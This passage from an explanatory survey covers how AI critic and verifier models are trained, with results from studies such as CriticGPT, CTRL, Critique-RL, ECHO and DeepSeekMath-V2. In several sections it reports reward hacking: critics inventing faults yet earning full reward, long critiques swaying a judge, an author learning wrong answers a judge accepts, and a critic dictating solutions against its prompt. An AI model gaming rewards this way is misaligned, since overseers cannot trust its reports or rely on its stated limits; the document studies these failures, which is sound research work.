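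The critic found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI was using for training, which was useful to the company. The fourfold difference is easy to overinterpret, however. The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the "flawless" data was bad. The critique could also raise the figure by directing contractors to weaker answers and by persuading them to mark an answer down. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the contractor did not report a problem that serious.

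The test did not include prompted ChatGPT, which is a larger limitation for choosing between training and prompting. The trained critic was useful outside code, but a prompted reviewer might have found just as many errors.

When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, contractors were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones.

### Harder code and more natural bugs

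In a separate experiment on harder problems, contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Seeing a critique of each solution did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. They used an early critic without the search, so it's unclear from this experiment how the final system would have done.

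Newer models have produced a more encouraging result on similar problems, with prompting alone and an AI judge instead of the contractors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared a judge that saw only the author's defence of its solution with one that also saw a critic's arguments. With Qwen3.5-122B as author and critic and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the critic raised the judge's score, an average of F1 on correct and incorrect solutions, by 14 points. Two other pairs of models showed no significant gain on code. Across the paper's experiments, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments covered only five pairs of models, but it fits OpenAI's failure, in which the critics could not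 spot the bugs themselves.

The study is also limited by how short its code was. The average tampered answer was about 400 tokens long, and 95% were under about 660. The critic never had to search a repository or follow a fault across several files, as a reviewer of the web shop patch would. McAleese and colleagues also did not study bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to show in a quotation.

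Even the "natural" bugs were a favourable sample, since a person had already caught every one of them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. It introduced *CRBugBench*, a set of 1,800 review tasks from real software projects. The best review agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards.

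The inserted bugs have the opposite bias, because contractors made them difficult on purpose. Artificial bugs can also be too easy. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on hardware designs containing either a real bug written by a language model or a simple mutation, such as a swapped operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 mutations on the same designs. OpenAI required contractors to beat a current critic, which guards against bugs that are too easy but doesn't make the mix of bug types realistic.

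McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the bugs, hoping the bugs would look more like a model's ordinary mistakes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) instead asked coding agents to add a feature to existing software and kept the cases in which the agent broke something by accident. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 from other datasets. They were training agents to fix bugs, so it remains to be shown that accidental bugs are also better for training critics.

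### Does a better critic lead to a better model?

OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve models that learn from human ratings, but the study did not test whether it would. Running the whole training process with and without the critic was too expensive, so McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce better labels and therefore a better model. They noted that this assumption could fail if a critic removed some human biases but introduced consistent new ones, which training would then amplify. Without comparing the trained models, they also could not say which balance of missed bugs and false alarms was best.

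In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a version of the missing experiment on mathematics problems, with an AI judge in place of human raters. They trained one Gemini model as both author and critic, while a weaker model judged whether the author's answer was correct. The author's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% when the judge had no critic. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%.

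The difference grew as training went on. Without a critic, the author learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. But the risk that McAleese and colleagues had described also appeared in early runs. The critic learned to write long critiques, which swayed the judge and won almost every time until Kenton and colleagues imposed limits of up to 150 words. The main comparison was with no critic, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit a prompted critic would have provided.

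When it announced CriticGPT, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate similar models into its rating process. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, whose lead author had devised Force Sampling Beam Search, wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks, and their later Codex reviewer added reasoning, tools and access to the whole repository.

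## Where do examples of good criticism come from?

CriticGPT's training data came from contractors who planted bugs and ranked critiques by hand. Most developers need a cheaper source. A training example consists of a task, a piece of work, a critique of that work and usually a label for whether the critique or its verdict is right. Such examples are scarce because people usually fix a bug or give an answer a low rating without writing down what was wrong. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 60,000 comparisons between two answers to the same question, but only 12,000 included a person's reasons for preferring one answer.

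Critiques are also hard to grade, because many different critiques of the same work can be good. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) collected criticisms of machine-learning papers that several reviewers had raised and the papers' authors had accepted. When GPT-5.2 reviewed the same papers, only 13% of its comments matched one of these criticisms, but by a separate estimate, authors would have accepted and acted on 46% of its comments. Grading the model against the collected criticisms would therefore mark most of its useful comments as wrong. Deciding whether two comments make the same point is hard too. Three researchers who tried had an agreement score of about 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

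### Human critiques

An early approach was to collect critiques that people had already written online. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took questions from Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit communities, treating comments as answers and replies to those comments as critiques. In one record, someone asks when Internet Explorer will support rounded corners. A commenter answers that version 8 won't, and that Microsoft hasn't announced anything beyond that. The person replying asks somebody to please kill the browser, and says the answer is obviously wrong because version 9 is supposed to support rounded corners.

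Wang and colleagues used community votes to identify good criticism. A reply that disputed an answer had to score above 2 and higher than the answer. They also searched for words such as "wrong" and "disagree", and for answers that their writers had edited after the reply. Votes are a rough guide to accuracy, since readers also reward wit and confidence, and the examples keep the tone of the replies as well as their content.

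Wang and colleagues also paid experts $8 per critique, which gave them 1,317 usable examples. One critique points out that a recipe for home-made clay should call for baking soda, not "baking power". The forum replies were more varied and informative, but adding the experts' critiques improved the trained model. In human evaluations, that 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

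More recent work has found that training a model to imitate human critiques can make it worse at judging answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their 12,000 human critiques and tested how well each could pick the better of two answers. Gemma3-12B's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 63.1 to 65.2, but Qwen3-4B's fell from 62.9 to 61.4.

Li and colleagues got more out of the same critiques by using them as marking schemes. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into lists of key points. One helper model learned to write such a list for any pair of answers, and another learned to compare a critique with the list and mark each point as covered, missing or misstated. The critique's score is

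key-point F1 = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × misstated)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. During RL, the model earned this score on top of its reward for choosing the right answer, and earned nothing if it chose the wrong one. The helpers are not needed after training.

With this method, Qwen scored 69.2 and Gemma 70.3, compared with 65.9 and 67.4 for RL that rewarded only the choice. A model choosing between two answers is often right by luck, and rewarding only the choice also rewards whatever reasons it gave. When Gemma chose correctly, GPT-5.5 judged 17% of its critiques unreliable after comparing them with the human ones. Without the reward for key points, the figure was 26%.

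### Planted errors

If somebody plants an error, the critique writer knows what to look for. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024), Xi, Yang and colleagues made flawed solutions to mathematics problems in three ways. They sampled a model repeatedly until it made a mistake of its own. They took a correct solution and made the model's output more random from a chosen step onward, so that any error had to come after that step. They also told the model to insert a particular kind of mistake and continue from there. The last method gives the most information about the error but least resembles how errors normally arise.

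Models asked to insert mistakes into solutions tend to insert easy ones. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on critiques of solutions into which a model had inserted mistakes. Most of the mistakes were simple, such as bad arithmetic, a confused variable or the wrong price range in a word problem. After training, the critic's corrected solutions had the right answer 49.0% of the time, down from 53.0%.

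CriticGPT's planted bugs did help, probably because contractors had made them hard to find. The two studies differ in many other ways, but a developer who plants errors automatically should at least check that they aren't too easy.

### Critiques from a stronger model

A stronger model can write critiques for far less money than a person can. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, spent an average of $0.29 on each of their 32,100 examples. But the stronger model also makes mistakes, and the model trained on its critiques copies them.

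Lan and colleagues asked four models to critique each answer. Every objection had to cite a sentence, describe the flaw, name the criterion it violated, rate its severity and suggest a change. GPT-4 then sorted the objections into seven classes. One was for accurate and helpful objections, and others were for complaints about sentences that had no flaw, wrong descriptions of a flaw and suggestions that would introduce new errors. GPT-4 merged the good objections into a final critique. Using four models helped only slightly. On a ten-point scale, with GPT-4 also acting as the grader, the critic scored 5.17 when trained on the merged critiques and 5.07 when trained on GPT-4's critiques alone.

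GPT-4's judgments of critiques were unreliable labels. Lan and colleagues used them to make pairs of better and worse critiques for RL, then had four small models revise the answer eight times with each critique. They kept a pair only if the critique GPT-4 judged better led to better revisions. RL on the filtered pairs raised the critic's score from 5.71 to 6.07, while RL on the unfiltered pairs lowered it to 4.84.

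Xi and colleagues filtered critiques by testing whether a smaller model could use them to correct flawed solutions. The model tried ten times with each critique, and the researchers kept the critique only if more than 30% of the attempts succeeded. When crowdworkers checked five samples of 100 examples, they rated 1.2% as low quality. In one record, the problem is to find how many positive integers x make x² + 4x + 4 less than 20. The flawed solution rewrites the inequality as (x + 2)² < 16 and gives the answer 5. According to the critique, the factoring is correct, but the right-hand side should still be 20 and the correct answer is 2.

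That figure is impressive, but the filter can let through critiques with unhelpful explanations. The critique in this record reveals the answer, so a successful revision doesn't show that the explanation helped.

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used human labels to filter critiques. The researchers took solutions in which people had marked each step as correct or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued one step at a time, then looked for flaws in its own critique or tried another way of checking the step. The researchers kept only the solutions where every final verdict matched the human label, about 4,500 in all. Even in this filtered set, the model's first critiques had approved 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps (14%) and rejected 3% of the correct ones.

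A critique can agree with a label for bad reasons. *DeepCritic* presents as a success one critique its finished model wrote of a solution to a math problem. The task was to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the first integer x, writes the sum as 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The critic argues at length that y only has to be even, and rejects the step.

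But the claim is true. Since x is even, 4x is a multiple of 8, so y² leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8. That is possible only if y leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which makes both y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4. The critique doesn't account for x being even. The solution doesn't justify the claim, which may be why the paper marks the step as wrong, but the critique gives a different, mistaken reason. A filter or reward based only on the verdict would accept this critique.

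### Checking against a reference solution

Tang and colleagues wanted to train a critic without using a stronger model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often approved wrong solutions when critiquing them unaided, so they gave it a correct reference solution to the same problem. The model analyzed the reference, critiqued the other solution step by step, gave a verdict and wrote a correction. The same model then checked the correction without the reference, and they kept the critique only if it found no errors in the correction.

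In one rejected case, the critique of a trigonometry solution missed the first error, at step 12, and its correction reached a conflicting answer. In a case that passed, the critique found a mishandled continuity requirement in step 3, and the correction reached the right answer.

About 342,000 of 665,000 critiques passed the filter. The pass rate was 92% on school word problems but only 27% on olympiad problems, so the filter leaves little data on the problems where a critic would need the most help. It also relies on the same kind of unaided checking that had already been too lenient. Removing the filter modestly lowered the critic's F1 at locating errors, from 40.2 to 37.2, and its correction accuracy, from 56.8% to 56.0%.

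The answer keys had errors too. Tang and colleagues produced them with other models, and when people checked 100 of the answers, about 85 were right.

Training on 170,000 of the surviving critiques still helped. On deliberately incorrect solutions, the share the critic corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On the model's own solutions, the result rose only slightly, from 61.7% to 62.9%.

### Labels from use

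People's replies to criticism often show whether it was any good. Mun and colleagues collected reviews of about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, along with the authors' replies. For example, a reviewer of a paper on control systems asks how the authors measured their model's learning error. The comment counts as a success if the authors agree that this is missing and promise to add it, or defer it to future work, and as a failure if they dispute it.

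GPT-4.1 read the replies and assigned the labels. In a human check, its labels for whether the authors agreed were right 93.6% of the time, but authors accept most comments, so a labeller could score well by nearly always choosing "agreed". Two members of the research team gave the same label to 87.4% of 111 comments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.00, because two people who nearly always choose "agreed" will nearly always match. Mun and colleagues prefer a variant that treats both labels as equally common, which gives 0.75. There is little evidence under either measure that GPT-4.1 correctly labels the rare rejected comments, which a critic needs to learn what not to write.

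Authors also have reason to be agreeable, as the paper acknowledges, because the reviewers they are replying to help decide whether their work gets accepted. Code review provides similar signals when a developer accepts a comment or merges a suggested change, and these have similar problems.

Mun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful comments, then applied DPO. Some of the DPO pairs contrasted reviews with more and fewer successful comments. Others contrasted a good comment with a version that GPT-5 mini had deliberately spoiled, for instance by making it vague or factually wrong. Thirteen researchers then judged feedback on their own papers:

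| Reviewer | Comments the authors found valid | Comments they would act on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 41.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 58.1% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 72.3% | 56.9% |

With only about 65 comments per model, the trained model's lead over the model it was trained from isn't statistically significant in either column. Its comments were significantly more specific and helpful, though. A stronger general model with a one-line prompt did better than both.

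### What the critique writer could see

Many critique writers have information that the trained critic will lack when it reviews real work.

| Critiques | Extra information for the writer | Test for keeping a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, experts | Correct answer | Human quality control |
| Xi and colleagues, flawed solutions | Correct solution, or details of the error | Revisions succeed |
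| Lan and colleagues | Criteria and, except in mathematics and code, a model answer | GPT-4 approves each objection |
| Yang and colleagues | None | Verdicts match human labels |
| Tang and colleagues | Correct solution | Model approves the correction |
| Mun and colleagues | None | Authors agree and promise to act |

A reviewer who has the correct solution can see that the answers differ and then look for a step to mark as wrong. Tang and colleagues found that their model approved every intermediate step, then marked the final one incorrect because the answer didn't match the reference.

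The student learns to imitate a critique without seeing the reference that its writer relied on. It is rewarded for writing that the last step is wrong even though nothing in its input shows why. It can't learn from evidence it never sees, so it may learn only how often critics make such statements and how confident they sound. The statement that "the correct count is 2" would carry the same risk on a harder problem, because the critique doesn't show how to get that number. This also happens with code when the writer has seen the hidden tests fail. GPT-5.5 knew which attempts had succeeded when it wrote the analyses that trained Hu and Chong's verifier.

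Filtering critiques after they are written can have a similar effect, even if the writer had no extra information. In Yang and colleagues' work, the writer never saw the human labels, but a critique that reached the right verdict by luck would still pass the filter.

One remedy is to make the critic produce the missing information itself. Lan and colleagues trained theirs to write the criteria and a reference answer before its critique, so that it bases its objections on information it will also have when deployed. Leaving out the reference answers lowered the critiques' quality score from 5.71 to 5.21. The extra text makes each review longer, and a wrong reference answer could lead to wrong objections.

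Li and colleagues instead limit the information the model gets. When all of its attempts at a comparison fail, it revises one using the key points. It isn't told which answer people preferred or that its choice was wrong, so it can't just switch its verdict. If the revision succeeds, the model trains on it as a response to the original question alone.

### Correct work among the examples

A critic trained only on objections can fit the data by always objecting, so it also needs examples of sound work with critiques that approve it. These approvals are harder to check than they look, because a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. Xi and colleagues kept an approval only if GPT-4o had marked every step as right in a solution with the right final answer. If GPT-4o marked a step as wrong, either the solution or GPT-4o was mistaken, and they discarded the example without finding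 out which.

The best proportion depends on what the critic is for. Tang and colleagues tried three mixtures with 10,000 examples each:

| Correct solutions in training | F1 at locating errors | Correction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.0 | 56.6% |
| 50% | 40.2 | 56.8% |
| 75% | 38.1 | 55.1% |

Training on more flawed work made the critic slightly better at locating errors, but the experiment didn't include a critic trained without any correct work. Lan and colleagues used degrees of quality, with a poor, a middling and a good answer to most questions. Training on all three worked better than training on any one kind.

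A critic must also learn to limit how many comments it makes. Prompted Qwen3-8B made about 21 comments per paper, while human reviewers made fewer than six. After fine-tuning on successful human comments, the model made about four.

### What imitation teaches

Fine-tuning made that reviewer's comments more like a human's. The share that matched a point several reviewers agreed on doubled from 6.9% to 13.8%, slightly above GPT-5.2. But the share that authors would probably accept and act on rose only from 8.0% to 9.2%, until DPO raised it to 14.7%. The acceptance figures come from a model that predicts authors' replies and isn't very accurate.

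Imitation can also teach a model to reject work before it can reliably tell good work from bad. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Hu and Chong's verifier began to reject many good coding attempts along with the failed ones.

*DeepCritic* gives the clearest measurement of how much a critic can learn by copying a larger model's critiques. Yang and colleagues describe their supervised fine-tuning stage as teaching the format of a careful critique. They scored critics by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed solutions, where they had to locate the first error, and their accuracy on correct ones. Fine-tuning on 4,500 critiques from a 72-billion-parameter model raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 34.1 to 54.1, almost matching the larger model's 54.6. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a general reasoning model the same size as the student, scored 63.4 with prompting alone. Reinforcement learning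 that rewarded correct verdicts then raised the student's score above its teacher's, to 63.5 with 14,200 automatically labelled solutions and 67.1 with 40,700 human-labelled ones.

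## Can a critic be rewarded for what its criticism achieves?

*DeepCritic* used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, but a critic can learn to reject flawed work without learning to say anything useful about it. Other methods reward the critic when the author agent's revision succeeds, or when the critic's objections prove valid when checked. These rewards have produced critics that help on code, mathematics and simulated agent tasks, but each has a loophole that lets a critic score well without giving good criticism.

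### Three rewards

In their simplest forms, the rewards are:

verdict reward = 1 if the critic's verdict is right, otherwise 0

revision reward = 1 if the author's revision succeeds, otherwise 0

validity reward = valid objections / all objections raised

The verdict reward only requires knowing whether the original work was right. The revision reward requires a revision from the author and a set of tests or a known answer to score it against. The validity reward requires someone to check whether the objections are valid. The key-point F1 in *EnGRICH* is a validity reward that also counts omissions.

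The web shop patch, which doesn't fix the crash in the shopping basket, shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of the patch and the author agent revises it once after each.

| Critique | Verdict reward | Revision reward | Validity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: approves the patch | 0 | 0 | No objections to check |
| B: rejects it for a fault that doesn't exist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
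| C: rejects it because the basket still crashes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: rejects it for a fault that doesn't exist, then supplies a finished patch | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only C is good criticism. The verdict reward can't distinguish it from B or D, and the revision reward can't distinguish it from D.

Under GRPO, the mean of the group's revision rewards is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A and B get an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, while C and D get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. Every word of a critique gets the same advantage, so training makes the critic more likely to report D's imaginary fault as well as to propose its working patch.

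If all four revisions had succeeded, or all four had failed, the spread would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the group. Luck also affects the reward, since a critique that gives the author an even chance of success earns nothing half the time. Averaging several revisions per critique reduces this noise but takes more computation. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) tried one and five continuations per critique when training their critic, Caddie, in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*. The final results were similar, so they used one.

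### Training on the author's revisions

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the revision reward to train a code critic. Its method, CTRL, trains one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open 32-billion-parameter model, as the critic and keeps a second copy frozen as the author. The author writes a solution to a programming problem, the critic comments on it, and the author revises it. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to label the critiques.

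Few of an untrained critic's comments lead to a successful fix, which leaves RL little to reinforce. Xie and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model wrote the training critiques with the help of hints based on test results. For a partly working solution, the hint gave the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. For a solution that failed every test, the hint was to advise starting over. The researchers then trained the model to write the same critiques without the hints.

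The RL stage used 18,820 problems, and the critic wrote eight critiques of each solution. The researchers had first tried PPO, the method used to train CriticGPT, but the second network that PPO requires to predict the reward gave unstable predictions.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all problems. "Fixed" solutions went from wrong to right in the first revision, and "broken" ones from right to wrong.

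| Critic | Solved after one revision | Fixed | Broken | Solved after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – | – | – |
| Same model, prompted | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10.7 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| After SFT | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | – |
| After SFT and RL (CTRL) | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Same model, prompted, with test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 | – |

SFT alone did no better than prompting, because the critic's feedback fixed more wrong solutions but also broke more correct ones. RL prevented most of that breakage. In the first round, GPT-4o's critiques fixed as many solutions as CTRL's, so CTRL's advantage in that round came entirely from breaking fewer. The difference adds up over repeated rounds.

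CTRL has two proper prompted baselines. One uses the same model with the same information, so it isolates the effect of training. The other, GPT-4o, was a strong model in 2024 but is far behind current ones. The last row is a warning for anyone planning to train a critic, because an untrained reviewer that could see the test results did as well after one revision as the trained critic that couldn't. That reviewer also knew from the test results which solutions to leave alone, information that many real tasks don't provide.

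CTRL's critic didn't lead on every benchmark. When GPT-4o wrote the code, CTRL's critiques raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, more than either prompted critic did. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o solved 33.4% after CTRL's critiques and 35.4% after those of the untrained Qwen model.

### Why the revision alone is not enough

A critic rewarded only for the author's revisions may never learn to tell good work from bad. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Critique-RL* on school mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model as both author and critic. They tried three rewards based on the author's answers. The first was the score of the revised answer. The second subtracted the original answer's score, so that only a change counted. The third gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 if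 the final answer was wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. It learned to protect correct answers but got little better at correcting wrong ones. The third reward made its suggestions more aggressive, so they fixed more wrong answers but continued to spoil right ones. With each reward, the critic's verdicts improved on one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and got worse on the other.

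A likely reason is that a critic that can't tell which answers are wrong can still do well under these rewards. The author was right about two-thirds of the time before any critique, so leaving the answer alone usually earns the reward. If the reward for fixing an answer is five times the reward for preserving one, objecting is the better strategy. Subtracting the original score doesn't help in a method like GRPO, because all the critiques in a group concern the same answer and the subtracted amount cancels out.

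CTRL's results fit this account. Supervised fine-tuning on critiques informed by test results raised the F1 of its verdicts from 61.2 to 68.6, averaged over passing and failing solutions. Reinforcement learning on revisions then added only half a point.

Critique-RL instead trains the critic in two stages. The first uses only the verdict reward. The second uses

reward = revision reward + weight × verdict reward

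with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and of correct verdicts, with Qwen2.5-7B as author and critic. MATH consists of competition problems and GSM8K of school problems.

| Critic | MATH, solved | MATH, verdicts | GSM8K, solved | GSM8K, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – |
| SFT | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
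| CTRL | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |

The order of the stages seems to matter less than keeping both rewards. With the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, the full method solved 48.6% of the MATH problems. This fell to 47.6% without the first stage, 47.3% without the verdict reward and the penalty in the second stage, and 45.9% without the second stage.

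Critique-RL is weak evidence on whether training a critic works better than prompting one, because its main experiments include no critic that was only prompted. Even the weakest critic had been trained on 6,000 example critiques. Xi and colleagues did test an untrained critic on news summaries. Its advice raised the average score by 0.25 points, compared with 1.12 for the trained critic's. But the untrained critic was only a 7-billion-parameter model, and the reward model that graded the summaries had also supplied the training reward. Some of the trained critic's advantage could therefore come from learning what that reward model scores highly.

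The gap between training a critic and training the author is smaller than the table suggests. SCoRe, which trains one model to correct its own answers, reached 56.5% on MATH with the same 7-billion-parameter model, 1.9 points behind Critique-RL. Its verdicts were much less accurate, at 72.5%. A separate critic adds little here for someone who can train the author and only wants more problems solved.

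### Training the critic alongside the agent

The methods so far keep the author frozen. If the author is also training, its mistakes change, and advice that helped earlier may no longer be useful. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this critic staleness in *No More Stale Feedback*. Their method, ECHO, updates an agent and its critic together.

In each training step, the agent attempts a task and an official scorer grades the attempt. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques. The agent tries again with each one, and GRPO updates both models from the new scores. The agent's reward is its new score, while the critic's reward is

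gain = ln((1 − old score + 0.1) / (1 − new score + 0.1))

Raising the agent's score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns the critic a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. This is meant to encourage the critic to keep pointing out small flaws when the agent is nearly perfect. The old score cancels out within a GRPO group, as in Critique-RL, so in practice the logarithm widens the gaps between high-scoring retries of the same task. It still seems to help, since replacing it with the plain difference in scores lowered the result on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 90.0 to 86.7.

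The other environments are household chores described in text (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require searching (DeepSearch). The agent and critic in this table are both Qwen3-4B.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Agent, with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
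| Agent and critic together (ECHO) | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

The agent scored lower with a frozen critic than with no critic in two of the four environments, and by more than ten points on SciWorld. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent took outdated advice too seriously. In the full method, the critic's advice changed during training. On WebShop, a separate model classed 62% of early critiques as general guidance and 13% as pointing to a precise error. Late in training, 9% were general guidance and 42% pointed to a precise error.

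The frozen critic is the closest thing to a prompted baseline in this study, but it is a weak one, with only 4 billion parameters. The study tests GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only as agents, so it doesn't show how well a strong prompted critic would do in the same loop. Such a critic's advice might become outdated more slowly, since it could adapt to the errors it found.

ECHO's critic also sees the official score, which few deployed reviewers do. It is prompted to treat that score as absolutely correct and to answer "none" if the attempt earned full marks. It therefore never has to decide whether the work is good, which is the ability that Critique-RL found hardest to preserve. In late training, a retry guided by the critic gained 7.5 points on WebShop, compared with 0.2 for a retry without it, but some of that difference may come from the score rather than the criticism. ECHO is good evidence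 that a critic can help train an agent, but much weaker evidence about whether that critic could review finished work whose score is unknown.

### Right verdict, invented faults

Neither the verdict reward nor the revision reward checks whether the critic's objections are true. One of the sample critiques published with CTRL shows the problem. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The solution counts each kind separately and adds the totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both conditions. The critic correctly rejects the solution and makes a vague remark about overlap, but then falsely objects that the code doesn't consider every substring. It advises checking all substrings one at a time.

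A revision that followed this advice would give the right answer and earn full reward, but it would run more slowly than one that subtracted the overlap. Such advice may help explain why 16.6% of solutions on LiveCodeBench timed out after CTRL's critiques, up from 10.5% before.

False objections matter more when no test can settle the question, as with written proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored the training proofs. At first, the verifier's reward depended on its output format and on

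score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns the full reward even if every flaw it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The new reward was

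reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 and the verifier gives it 0.5 because of a gap that isn't there. The old reward is 1. If the meta-verifier detects that the gap doesn't exist and grades the analysis 0, the new reward is 0. The new reward multiplies its terms, so an accurate score can't make up for false objections.

With this reward, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. A successful reward would produce this result, but the grades came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it. Grades from mathematicians who hadn't contributed to the training data would be more convincing.

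Checking an objection should be easier than finding one, since the checker knows where to look. Shao and colleagues relied on this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and several meta-verifier checks voted on every analysis that reported a problem. If the checks upheld enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If they upheld no objections, it got a 1. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

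They used the verifier to train a proof writer that also had to criticise its own proofs. Its reward was 0.76 × the proof's score + 0.24 × the quality of its self-criticism. A writer that produces a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains the proof's flaws and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition where the best human score was 90.

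That result shows that the whole system works, but not how much critique training contributed, because the study has no prompted verifier as a baseline. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only wrote proofs, which DeepSeek's verifier graded. The closest thing to a prompted reviewer was the proof writer before it learned to criticize its own work. When asked to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws.

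### When the critic does the task itself

Critique D in the web shop example earned its reward by giving the author a finished patch. If the author reliably copies what the critic gives it, this is the best possible strategy under the revision reward, because a correct solution always succeeds, while even an excellent hint leaves some chance of failure. Training discourages wrong solutions because they always fail. The revision reward was meant to teach criticism, but training on it gradually teaches the critic to solve the problems itself.

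Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on step-by-step mathematics, and after a few hundred training steps it began to supply solutions that the author could simply follow.

If the critic supplies the solution itself, the score goes up, but the author's work no longer matters, because the critic could have written the same text without reading the draft. The critic's solution is then used without anyone reviewing it. Any advantage from faults being easier to find than to avoid is lost, because the critic has to do the whole task. It also can't help with problems beyond its own ability. A developer who wants this arrangement would do better to have the critic write the work from the start.

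Most designs try to stop the critic from solving the task itself by instructing it not to. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, ECHO's allows one or two high-level suggestions, and *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tells its critic to leave concrete actions to the coding agent. But RL gives a critic little reason to follow an instruction if breaking it doesn't lower the reward. Caddie's prompt tells the critic not to complete the task, yet its reward penalises only badly formatted advice. In one search task, the agent had already found the research paper it needed, and Caddie told it to return the answer and dictated the full title. Telling the agent that the search was over was useful, but dictating the title went against the prompt.

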